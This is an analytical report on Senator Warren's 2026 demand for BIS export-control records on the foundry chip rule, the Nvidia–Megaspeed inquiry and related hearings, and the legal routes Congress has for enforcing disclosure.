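Warren might have more freedom with the totals. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), a case about a public request for export data, Commerce had released aggregate figures but withheld much of the specific information, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the withholding. If Commerce could make aggregate figures public then, it would struggle to explain why the number of foundry applications must stay secret now.

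### Request 4: letters on whether the requirements still applied

The fourth request overlaps with the second but covers more recipients. Warren asked for any letter to a company "or representative of any company" about whether, or how far, the license requirements associated with the foundry rule remained in effect. That could include BIS's replies to a chip designer, a trade association or a law firm asking on a foundry's behalf.

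Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) says that the foundry rule "remains in effect", unlike the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren could agree with that, so a BIS letter saying only that the rule was still in force would not resolve her question. BIS would need to say whether a foundry that could not overcome the presumption needed a license for a country like Malaysia.

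BIS's public description of the rule had already moved closer to Warren's account of it. In January 2025, BIS wrote that the rule imposed "a broader license requirement" on manufacturers. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), published that April, instead described the rule as "adding certain presumptions". This is slight evidence, because the document still cited the provision that contained the worldwide requirement, and the sentence was only background to a deadline change. The evidence would be stronger if BIS had used the same description when a company asked about licenses.

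A letter confirming that foundries needed licenses worldwide would support BIS here too, but its date would matter. A June 2025 letter would show that the agency had kept the requirement in force for foundries from the start, while a June 2026 letter would look more like an attempt to fix the problem after outside experts had raised it.

### Request 5: quarterly reports and customer-vetting forms

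Foundries write the quarterly reports on authorized designers under 15 C.F.R. § 743.9, part of BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification* rules. Foundries can leave out any designer that is also on BIS's approved list.

Warren's request probably covers five reports from each foundry with such customers. The first was due after the non-enforcement decision but covered earlier sales, from January 15 to April 30, 2025, so it would provide a baseline. If the foundry filed it before May 13, however, it falls outside her request. The other four cover sales through April 2026. The next report was due in late August, after her deadline.

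Each report comes with the customer-vetting form in Supplement No. 2 to Part 743. The form includes questions on whether any parent, subsidiary or ultimate beneficial owner has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, and whether the designer refused to say who would use the chips. An investigator could check the foundry's explanation of any "yes" against company records to see whether a poor explanation was accepted.

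These records would not directly reveal an order that went through the foundry gap, because the reports leave out unvetted designers. But if a foundry reported sales in May 2025 and then stopped while still supplying the same designers, it may have concluded that the whole rule had lapsed. Unbroken reporting would support Moolenaar's statement that foundries had kept following the rule, although a foundry could file every report and still ship to an unvetted designer without a license.

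The reports could also expose a different kind of front company. A designer based in Taiwan can become authorized without individual vetting by BIS, so a Chinese buyer might prefer to work through one. In April 2026, BIS extended this option until the end of the year. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at BIS, told S&P Global that designers from allied countries could keep their status without worrying that it would expire in 180 days. For those designers, the foundry's report is one of the few ways BIS learns about the customer.

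### Request 6: drafts and internal assessments

In her last request, Warren asked for every version of the June 17 FAQ, including drafts, and for any assessment of whether the non-enforcement decision affected the foundry rule's license requirements.

An archived copy of the FAQ under its original filename is already public, and Warren cites it in her letter. An earlier draft with a question about foundries would show that officials had considered the problem and decided not to address it in the FAQ. Drafts with only the published question would suggest that the filename was a mistake.

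The assessments might be more important, because this part of the request could reach back before May 13, 2025. A memo from early May 2025 warning that foundries would no longer need licenses for Malaysia would disprove Warren's statement that the administration "inadvertently" weakened the rule, and would be worse for Commerce than an oversight. A memo concluding that the foundry rule had its own worldwide requirement would help BIS show it acted in good faith, even if the conclusion was doubtful. If no assessment existed, Warren's description of the change as inadvertent would seem about right.

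These are also the records Commerce could most easily withhold under the clause, since BIS staff presumably wrote most of them. The executive branch also tends to protect internal deliberations more strongly than finished decisions.

Warren's best answer is that the statute covers "information pertaining" to license determinations, which would include an assessment of a license requirement. That argument is stronger for a memo about a particular foundry's application than for a general legal analysis. She would also have a better claim to anything in the file that came from outside BIS. If BIS sent a draft to a chip company and received comments, it obtained the comments, even if the draft itself does not count as information it obtained.

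### The letter of July 29 on staffing and delays

In her July 29 letter to Lutnick and Kessler, Warren asked about BIS's routine work and requested answers by August 12. She did not quote the disclosure clause. She repeated the complaint about loopholes left by the AI Diffusion Rule but did not ask about foundries (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Besides the longer processing times for licenses, her main figures are these:

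- The Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. This figure is for the whole department, and Warren asked how many people had left BIS.
- BIS processed 30,500 licenses in 2025, 20% below the annual average for 2019–2023.
- It had added no companies to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, after adding 465 entries in 2023.

The Senate Banking Committee's July 30 press release, *Warren Presses Trump Administration* (2026), repeats most of these figures. The letter is inconsistent about the Entity List. Warren writes that there had been no additions since October, but later asks why there were "only" four in 2026. She seems to have confused additions with the four regulatory updates that she says BIS published that year.

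The disclosure clause would not have helped with most of her questions, such as whether Kessler was personally reviewing applications, because the answers may not exist in any record. It might have helped with her question about how many applications BIS had received, since that information comes from the agency's electronic filing system. She also asked for BIS's 2024 annual report, which ECRA separately requires the agency to send to Congress.

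The delays would be a drawback of closing the foundry gap, because a worldwide license requirement makes honest customers wait for a decision too. By BIS's original forecast, the foundry rule would add only about 1% to the number of applications the agency processed in 2025. Those cases could still take more work than most, because officials would have to find out who was behind companies they had never dealt with.

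## How the administration responded

By early December 2026, neither Warren nor the Commerce Department appeared to have announced a reply to the July demand. The department's export-control records became a much bigger political issue in November, when newspapers reported that a federal inquiry into Megaspeed, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, had stalled after Nvidia intervened. Warren and Coons asked three offices to preserve records, and Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of Warren's committee, later made his own demands. Lutnick agreed, under threat of a subpoena, to testify publicly on December 17.

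### After the August 7 deadline

BIS had not answered a newspaper's questions by July 23, the day Warren published her letter. No reply, refusal or briefing appears to have become public since then.

Commerce could have answered in private. Neither side had to announce a delivery of records, and Warren could not have published companies' confidential material on her own. Commerce took nearly two months to answer the December 2025 demand about the H200, and the public learned of that answer from a statement by Warren and Meeks. A similar delay would have put this reply in early October. Warren would have had good reason to publicize a flat refusal, so the silence may instead reflect something like slow talks over what the request covered, but this is a guess.

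BIS changed the foundry rule in November, but the new text would not show what the agency had told companies over the previous 18 months, which most of Warren's requests were about.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced AI chips since June 2024, according to the November 11 letter from Warren and Coons. In October 2025, Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) asked Lutnick to investigate the company, describing it as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. He cited a New York Times report that described nearly empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data center where US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes.

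BIS had already opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether Megaspeed's chips were going to China, according to a CBS News report relayed in the Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a government timeline cited in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

On November 9, 2026, the New York Times reported that the inquiry had halted after Nvidia intervened, and Bloomberg published a similar story the same day. Members of Congress who relied on these reports described the outcome differently. Warren and Coons wrote that the investigation had reportedly moved to the Justice Department and then changed after contacts between Nvidia and Commerce officials. In a November 12 letter posted by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative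 Richard Neal wrote that Commerce had suspended the investigation. They asked Lutnick to preserve records on semiconductor tariffs, Nvidia's export licenses and the department's dealings with the company. Senator Maria Cantwell also called it a suspension in a letter released on November 16 with the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). She demanded that Lutnick stop advanced chips from reaching companies tied to China.

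Transferring the case to the Justice Department, which can bring criminal charges, may be an escalation, while suspending the inquiry may leave nobody investigating. The Milwaukee Sun reported that the Justice Department declined to comment. Warren and Coons wrote that the department was reportedly investigating Megaspeed, and they asked Commerce to keep records of any "transfer, suspension, or termination", so their request covers both possibilities.

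Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, reportedly intervened. Warren and Coons cited correspondence between Teter and Kessler in August 2025, and a reported call in which Teter spoke to Kessler about Singapore's reported detention of a Megaspeed executive. A supplier's lawyer can have proper reasons to contact an agency investigating a customer, and the order of events does not show that Teter's contacts changed the result.

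An Nvidia spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed and put it on its own block list in June 2025, although BIS had neither added Megaspeed to the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an is-informed letter about it. That date seems to conflict with Cantwell's claim that the suspension allowed Megaspeed to keep acquiring advanced chips. If the decisive contacts took place in August 2025, Megaspeed would by then have needed another supplier. Cotton said instead that Megaspeed stopped ordering once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling that summer.

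The Megaspeed case bears on Warren's argument for reviewing buyers before a sale. BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for Singaporean companies without a Chinese parent. If Megaspeed had no such parent after separating from 7Road, Nvidia did not have to tell BIS about the sales in advance, and investigators had to ask for the records nearly a year after the purchases began. The case is not evidence of the foundry gap, because Megaspeed bought Nvidia's own products and nobody suggests that it ordered custom chips from a foundry.

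### What officials had been told

US officials suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of spying for China. The New York Times reported on October 29 that they saw Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as a target of a Chinese intelligence operation. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive but said in a prepared statement that he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. He resigned on November 12 (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*) and was back in the job by December 1.

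*Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) summarizes Axios reporting that a highly classified memo about the relationship had reached Lutnick. Warren and Coons referred to a memo that reportedly circulated among senior officials before President Trump's trip to China in May 2026. The important question for the records dispute is whether the people approving chip exports knew about the warning. The memo's existence does not settle that question, because a memo can reach a cabinet secretary without the licensing staff seeing it.

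Members of the administration responded differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department and others had agreed to list Megaspeed as a national security concern, but that Commerce "has the pen". He said the Treasury, War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had for months supported adding the company to the Entity List (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case*, 2026). Trump publicly defended Lutnick (Bragg, *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*, 2026).

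The dispute among officials makes the records more valuable. If other departments pressed Commerce in writing to list Megaspeed, the correspondence would show when they did and what reasons Lutnick's staff gave for waiting.

### The letter of November 11

Warren and Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, wrote to Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff. They asked all three to preserve records about exports of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China, or to companies that might divert them there, and about the suspected intelligence operation. They also asked for written confirmation by November 17 that each office had issued preservation instructions, and for a congressional briefing on the national security risks.

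The senators' examples were assessments of the risk of letting Megaspeed buy advanced chips, any legal analysis of whether to warn Nvidia's leaders about the operation, and notes and transcripts of Huang's conversations with Trump. They also listed records of visits to count the chips at data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. Those counts could be among the most useful items, because comparing them with Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed might show how many chips were missing.

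| | Demand dated July 17 | Request of November 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Senders | Warren | Warren and Coons |
| Recipients | Kessler | Lutnick, Rubio and Miller |
| Main subject | License requirements for foundries and Chinese-owned buyers | Nvidia's exports, Megaspeed and the suspected intelligence operation |
| Action requested | Hand over six categories of records | Keep records, confirm the instructions and brief members |
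| Deadline | August 7, for the records | November 17, for the confirmation |

None of the three offices appears to have publicly confirmed that it issued the instructions. As with the July demand, they could have written to the senators privately.

### Preserving records and producing them

Preserving records means keeping them from being lost or destroyed. An office's lawyers usually tell the relevant staff what to keep, and the office suspends any routine deletion that would affect those files. Preservation alone does not let the senators who made the request see the records. Producing records means handing them over, and an office usually raises objections about executive privilege or companies' secrets at that stage.

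Commerce could agree to everything Warren and Coons asked about preservation and later refuse to release any records. For example, if Kessler had written a note after a call from Teter, Commerce would keep the note if it followed the November request, but the senators would still need a further request, or a subpoena from the committee, to read it.

The Federal Records Act and the Presidential Records Act, both of which Warren and Coons mentioned, already require federal agencies and the White House to keep many of their records. Their letter adds notice that Congress is interested in particular files, so an official who deleted messages after receiving it would have trouble claiming not to have known they mattered. Wyden and Neal cited two criminal statutes in their own letter. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1505, someone who destroys records to impede a congressional investigation can face up to five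 years in prison. Section 1519 carries up to 20 years for destroying records to influence an investigation within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

In their November request, Warren and Coons asked the offices to keep all records on the administration and enforcement of export controls for advanced AI chips, including licensing decisions and discussions between agencies. That would cover most of the papers Warren had demanded from Kessler in July, including the drafts and internal assessments. If Commerce heeded the request, those papers should still exist when control of Congress changes in January.

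Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also wrote to Lutnick and Kessler on November 18 to request a briefing, and sent a similar letter to Nvidia, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*.

### The hearings of December 2026

Most of the requests for testimony came on November 12. Three House chairmen wrote to Huang, Teter and Kessler that day, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Scott wrote separately to Huang and Lutnick. The table shows where each request stood on December 5.

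| Witness | Who asked | Setting and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Three House chairmen | Closed interview, December 1 | Took place |
| Tim Teter | Three House chairmen | Closed interview, December 2 | Took place |
| Jensen Huang | Senate Banking | Public hearing, December 3 | Took place |
| Jeffrey Kessler | House Foreign Affairs | Committee hearing, December 3 | Unclear |
| Jensen Huang | House Intelligence | Classified hearing, December 9 | Pending |
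| Howard Lutnick | Senate Banking | December 10, moved to a public hearing on December 17 | Pending |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Senate Banking | No date announced | Pending |

Huang's House interview lasted more than 11 hours. He began with a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China and Nvidia had complied with export-control law. According to a statement by Meeks that Gioino quoted, Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the interview that some Nvidia chips had reached China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that two days later he told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that the company had followed the rules. Smuggling and Nvidia's compliance can both be true, since a customer can divert chips after a lawful sale.

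Huang did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it, according to the Republican majority in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two House committees then released the 253-page record and counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Congress will need documents to learn most of this. BIS should already have some of them if Nvidia gave investigators the sales records they asked for in May 2025, and the disclosure clause would presumably cover them.

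House investigators asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favor to Alice Huang. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). This opinion does not establish what Huang intended or how Commerce officials reacted.

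Senator Andy Kim's account of the same interview bears more directly on Warren's July demand. According to Lotz and Pantazi, Kim said Teter had testified to having direct access to shape Commerce's export-control rules before the department issued them, and to sharing draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. This is Kim's description of a closed interview, and his reported remarks do not specify which rules he meant. Any written comments Nvidia sent BIS on such drafts would fit the disclosure clause, but Warren's sixth request would cover them only if they concerned the June 17 FAQ or the effect of the non-enforcement decision on the foundry rule.

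At the public hearing, Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials assure the company's board about his return. The day before Huang resigned, Warren and Coons had asked the White House to keep records of his conversations with Trump. It is unclear whether the White House treated their request as covering later calls.

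Senators had more trouble getting Lutnick to appear. He agreed in November to testify on December 10, then withdrew on December 1. Scott called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to testify. Commerce did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment. EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026) cites three people familiar with the talks who said the White House had first told Lutnick not to attend and later signaled that he could.

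On December 2 the Washington Post reported that Lutnick would testify in private on December 17 (quoted in Political Wire, *Lutnick Will Testify to Senators in Private Hearing*, 2026). After further negotiation he agreed to testify in public. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would appear voluntarily and had committed to answering the committee's questions. Cantwell has asked for her committee to join the hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, 2026).

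On December 3, the Banking Committee authorized Scott to subpoena Lutnick without another vote if he fails to appear. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, pushed for the motion, and nobody audibly opposed it. Lotz and Pantazi wrote that the subpoena would compel Lutnick's testimony but did not mention documents, so senators may have to rely on what he remembers or chooses to bring.

Warren addressed the July demand to Kessler, so he could probably say more about it than Lutnick. Brian Mast, who chairs House Foreign Affairs, had asked Kessler to appear on December 3, but it is unclear whether he did. Scott said on December 1 that he would summon Kessler too. Huang may have to answer further questions first. Rick Crawford, the House Intelligence chairman, has asked him to attend a classified hearing on December 9, according to *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech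 restrictions* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### The chairman's own requests for records

When Lutnick withdrew, Scott ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer. According to Williams and Cirrone (2026), in *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation*, he also told Nvidia to preserve records on alleged diversion to China, its internal export-control reviews and its communications with the Justice Department, and set a date of December 10. At the hearing, he said the order to Nvidia covered records "no matter how tangential" the company thought they were.

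Scott's letter to Commerce came close to Warren's July demand in asking for a list of every is-informed letter that BIS had issued under the EAR since January 1, 2025. Gioino reported the request as part of a letter about preserving records, but Scott probably wanted to receive the list, since Commerce might have to compile one before it could preserve it.

Scott asked about these letters for a different reason than Warren did. His request followed Nvidia's argument that the government had never formally warned it about Megaspeed. Gioino pointed out that if the list contains no letter giving that warning, Huang's defense becomes more convincing and Lutnick has more to explain.

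Scott's request covered more letters than Warren's, because he started in January 2025 and did not limit it to AI chips. But a list would not show what BIS told each company and would leave out advisory opinions and ordinary correspondence.

Scott's request for a complete list also weakly suggests that Commerce did not give the Banking Committee all the is-informed letters Warren demanded after August 7. If it had, his staff could have started with those and asked for the rest. But Warren might have received some letters without Scott's staff knowing, or Scott might have wanted a wider search.

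Scott has also given Warren's legal position some support. In his November letter to Huang, he cited ECRA and the Senate's standing rules as the basis for the Banking Committee's jurisdiction over export controls, the Milwaukee Sun reported. Commerce would therefore have to contradict the committee's Republican chairman to argue that the committee was not one "of appropriate jurisdiction" under the disclosure clause.

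## Whether the demand can be enforced

Warren could not enforce the July demand by herself. The disclosure clause requires Commerce to provide the records but sets no deadline or penalty, and a senator in the minority has few ways to compel an agency. Her position should improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and she will probably become chair of the Banking Committee. The committee's Democratic majority could then issue a subpoena. The Justice Department would still decide whether to prosecute an official who defied it, and a court fight could take years.

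### Michael McCaul's requests, 2020 to 2023

Rep. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, spent more than two years trying to get licensing records from BIS. On November 9, 2020, as ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he asked Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross for data on licenses to supply Chinese companies. He wanted quarterly updates listing the applicant, buyer, value and decision for each application. He did not quote the disclosure clause in the letter, which McCaul (2023) enclosed with a later demand, but he soon began saying that BIS was legally required to give him the data.

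BIS first told McCaul that the data he requested was too difficult and time-consuming to compile, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November*. Reuters then published much of the same information before BIS had sent him anything, and he took this as proof that BIS could have complied. The Reuters article suggests that BIS could have sent part of the data sooner, but it doesn't show that the full set was easy to assemble.

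BIS sent its first data on May 18, 2021, 190 days after the request. The data covered only Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, although McCaul had asked about every Chinese company on the Entity List. The table shows his main requests and what BIS had provided by January 13, 2023, according to his tally.

| Date of request | What McCaul asked for | What BIS had provided |
|---|---|---|
| November 9, 2020 | Licensing data on Chinese companies, updated every three months | One set of data on Huawei and SMIC, in May 2021 |
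| March 18, 2021, with Senator Marco Rubio | All license decisions for SMIC | Nothing |
| March 17, 2022, with Rubio | Monthly license decisions for SMIC | A two-page letter in December 2022, without the data |
| July 24, 2022 | Answers to written questions after a hearing | Nothing |
| November 1, 2022 | Records on the October 2022 chip controls, including is-informed letters | A two-page letter and 13 is-informed letters, on November 22, 2022 |

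The 13 is-informed letters that McCaul received are a useful precedent for Warren, who has asked for the same kind of document. He was still a ranking member at the time, and he had cited the section of ECRA that contains the disclosure clause. Commerce could say it provided the letters as a courtesy, but it would have to explain why it gave them to him and not to her.

Both replies from late 2022 came after the November 8 midterm elections, in which Republicans won the House and McCaul became next in line for the chairmanship. BIS may have become more responsive because he was about to gain the power to compel it. The evidence is weak, since BIS might have answered the November 1 request in three weeks anyway.

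### What the committee published

In October 2021 McCaul released figures from the data BIS had sent. According to VnExpress, they showed that BIS had approved 188 licenses for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021, in addition to the $61 billion in licenses for Huawei's suppliers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Urges BIS to Provide Legally Required Documents Before Hill Testimony* adds that BIS denied less than 1% of the applications. A document enclosed with McCaul's 2023 letter mistakenly attributes the combined total of about $100 billion to SMIC alone. The denial rate makes BIS look more permissive than it was, because the agency also returned some applications without action.

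The committee, which Democrats then controlled, released totals but not the details of individual licenses, in what McCaul's office called bipartisan action. A ranking member had obtained confidential data, and members of both parties had agreed to publish a version of it, much as the export statute provides.

BIS defended its partial response much as it had defended the delay. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Calls Out Misleading Answers from Under Secretary Pelter* says the agency told McCaul that providing everything would take too much effort. The disclosure clause has no exception for burdensome requests, but without a deadline BIS could always say it was still working on a request.

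### What changed when McCaul became chair

McCaul reissued his earlier requests on January 13, 2023, soon after becoming chair. He set a deadline of January 27 and threatened "compulsory process", which would include a subpoena. He also said BIS's lack of transparency was one reason for a 90-day review of whether Commerce should keep running the export-control system.

The Commerce Department responded to McCaul quickly. Secretary Gina Raimondo met him on January 19, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Failing to Cooperate With Export Control Oversight, Lawmaker Says*. A spokesperson promised to work with the committee to provide the information it needed, "consistent with our legal responsibilities". By the end of February the committee had newer licensing data and had agreed to release it. McCaul disclosed that the data showed $23 billion in approvals. BIS presumably supplied it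 after he became chair, because his January tally listed no licensing data after May 2021.

BIS defended the decisions behind the new figure, according to VnExpress. It said that the licenses mostly covered low-technology goods and other items that posed no significant security concern, and that four departments took part in the decisions. It also said that the Trump administration's review policies for some Chinese companies did not presume denial, that exporters tend to apply when they expect approval, and that companies leave many licenses partly unused. These are reasonable cautions against treating $23 billion in licenses as $23 billion in sales.

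Even in his new position, McCaul did not get everything he asked for. In March he again quoted the disclosure clause to BIS, this time to ask whether the agency had stopped issuing licenses for Huawei. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy* announced another deadline, March 16, but no subpoena.

BIS was slow under presidents of both parties. McCaul sent his first request to the first Trump administration and spent most of the next two years pressing the Biden administration. The second Trump administration took nearly two months to answer Warren and Meeks about the H200. If BIS took as long to respond to Warren's July demand as it did to McCaul's first request, she would receive the first records in late January 2027. Rubio, who signed two of McCaul's requests, is now secretary of state and one of the officials whom Warren and Coons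 asked in November to preserve records.

### What Warren could do without the majority

| Remedy | Can a ranking member use it alone? | Whose agreement does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Committee subpoena | No | The chair's, or a committee majority's |
| Contempt | No | The committee's and the full Senate's |
| Lawsuit | She can file one, but a court may refuse to hear it | Nobody's, though Senate backing would help |
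| Hold on a nominee | Yes, like any senator | Nobody's, but the majority can override it |
| Condition on BIS's funding | No | Both chambers' and normally the president's |
| New legislation | She can only introduce it | Both chambers' and normally the president's |

Warren can also put written questions to a witness once the chair has called a hearing. Under the committee's rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), a witness must answer them within 45 days of appearing. If Lutnick testifies on December 17, his answers would be due by January 31. She could ask whether Commerce considers itself bound by the disclosure clause, which the department has apparently not said in public. But the unanswered questions in McCaul's tally show that a witness can ignore this duty for months.

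### A committee subpoena

The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* explains that the Senate's standing rules let committees subpoena witnesses and documents. Each committee sets its own procedure. The Banking Committee's Rule 4(d) allows the chair to subpoena witnesses with the ranking member's agreement or by a majority vote, but it does not mention documents. A chair who wanted only records might therefore ask for a vote to avoid a dispute over authority, or summon an official and order that person to bring them.

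Under these rules, Warren and Tim Scott could together have subpoenaed a BIS official at any time since July. Lotz and Pantazi reported that on December 3 both said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board. Scott may be less eager to force the release of internal papers about a decision by his own party's administration, although he has himself asked Commerce for a list of is-informed letters.

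A subpoena would also avoid the argument over whether BIS "obtained" its own drafts and memos, because a committee can demand documents regardless of who wrote them. The subpoena must still concern a subject on which Congress could legislate. The Supreme Court read that requirement generously in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), a case about a Senate inquiry into the Justice Department. Fisher (2003), in *Congressional Investigations*, notes that the Court accepted the attorney general's performance or neglect of his duties as a proper subject. Warren is asking much the same question about whether BIS neglected its own rule.

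### Contempt

If an official defies a subpoena, the committee can vote to send a contempt resolution to the full Senate for a vote. Defying a congressional subpoena has been a crime since 1857, but federal prosecutors bring the case, and they work for the same president as the official. In 1982, the House held Anne Gorsuch, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, in contempt after she followed President Reagan's order to withhold documents. The Justice Department did not prosecute her.

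A civil lawsuit would be difficult too. 28 U.S.C. § 1365 lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but not against federal officials who refuse on the basis of an authorized government privilege. If the administration claimed privilege over BIS's memos, the Senate would need another legal basis for suing Kessler. The exclusion does not cover private companies, so the Senate could use the statute against a chip company that ignored a subpoena for its correspondence with BIS.

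Each chamber can also arrest and detain a person for contempt. The Supreme Court ruled in 1821 that the House must release its prisoner when it adjourns at the end of a Congress. Fisher notes that this limit does not apply to the Senate, which is a continuing body. Neither chamber has used the power since the 1930s, and the Senate seems very unlikely to have its sergeant at arms detain an under secretary over foundry records.

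A contempt vote is therefore useful mainly for the pressure it creates. Morton settled with the House in 1975 within weeks of a subcommittee's vote against him, before any prosecution. Fisher found that subpoenas and contempt votes usually end in an accommodation that gives both branches what they need. But that pattern depends on an administration that wants to avoid the fight.

### A lawsuit by one senator

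A federal court will hear a case only if the person suing has standing, meaning a concrete, personal injury that the court can remedy. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over a loss of power that affects the institution as a whole. Commerce would argue that this rule applies to Warren because she wants the records for a committee's work.

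Earlier cases about documents also favor the department. Feinstein's *Agencies' Responsibilities to Inform Congress* cites the appeals court's statement in the 1978 Exxon case that individual members cannot compel disclosure. In *Leach v. Resolution Trust Corp.* (1994), a district court dismissed a ranking member's suit for agency documents, citing his "failure to persuade his colleagues to authorize his request". Warren could answer that both chambers authorized requests like hers when they passed ECRA, so she needs no further permission from her colleagues.

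Warren's best support is *Maloney v. Murphy*, a case about Trump hotel records that House Democrats had requested under the "seven-member rule" for the Oversight Committee. They sued in 2017, and the district court dismissed the suit for lack of standing. In December 2020, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the dismissal. The majority reasoned that Congress had given the right to information to the requesting members themselves, so each was personally injured when the agency refused, much as a person is when an agency wrongly denies their freedom-of-information request.

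The Supreme Court agreed in May 2023 to review the appeals court's decision, but the members then dropped their suit, and the Court vacated the decision in June. Other judges may still find the reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

The reasoning also fits Warren's case imperfectly. Under the seven-member rule, an agency "shall submit" what the members ask for, whereas under the disclosure clause, Commerce makes information available "to a committee" when the ranking member asks. Warren could say that Congress gave her a personal right to trigger disclosure and that Commerce has denied her that right. The department could reply that any injury belongs to the committee, which has not voted to sue.

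Even with standing, Warren would face another obstacle. People who sue an agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, but ECRA exempts most of what officials do under it from that act's judicial review provisions. McCaul pointed to this exemption in 2022 when BIS officials said they had to worry about lawsuits from Chinese companies. Warren might instead ask for a writ of mandamus, a court order telling an official to perform a clear legal duty. That could work for license applications, which the disclosure clause plainly covers, but a judge would be unlikely to find that BIS has a clear duty to release its internal drafts.

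### Nominees, money and new laws

A senator can place a hold on a nominee by refusing to let the Senate skip its usual steps before a vote. According to the Congressional Record (2017), Grassley did this in June 2017 to Steven Engel, the nominee to lead the Office of Legal Counsel. Grassley objected that senators had not had enough opportunity to question Engel about the office's new opinion on individual members of Congress. The hold delayed Engel, but the Senate confirmed him that November.

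Warren could similarly delay nominees to BIS or other parts of Commerce until the department produced the records. The tactic is weaker than it was in 2017, because Senate Republicans changed Senate practice in September 2025 so that the chamber can confirm large groups of lower-ranking nominees at once. A hold might also leave BIS without officials it needs to process licenses, and Warren has already complained about delays there.

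Control over money has given Congress leverage since its first years. Fisher describes how Alexander Hamilton withheld some papers in 1790 while asking Congress to compensate Baron von Steuben, a Revolutionary War officer. Lawmakers could refuse to pass the bill, and they received enough of the documents to approve it. Kessler is in a similar position because he wants Congress to more than double BIS's enforcement budget. But withholding that money would harm the enforcement Warren wants to strengthen. Placing a condition on funds for senior officials' offices would pressure the people who control the records without reducing the number of investigators.

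Congress could fix the disclosure clause by amending it to add a deadline, state that it covers documents BIS writes, and give a ranking member the right to sue. It rewrote the export statute after the Morton dispute. In August 2025 it also enacted the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which requires Commerce to report annually on license applications involving certain companies on its restricted lists. That information resembles what McCaul had sought, but it would not reveal a foundry's sale to an unlisted Malaysian company when no license application was required.

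President Trump could veto any of these changes, and two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. Lawmakers could attach a change to a larger bill that he wanted to sign, but they would probably need Republican votes to pass it in the Senate.

### Grounds on which Commerce could refuse

**Requests by individual members.** Commerce could cite the 2017 opinion on ranking members, in which the Justice Department also concluded that no subpoena or contempt proceeding can enforce their requests. The department was more accommodating in 1984, when its guidance told agencies to give members' requests "very careful consideration" and suggested that disclosure would often be possible, according to the American Constitution Society.

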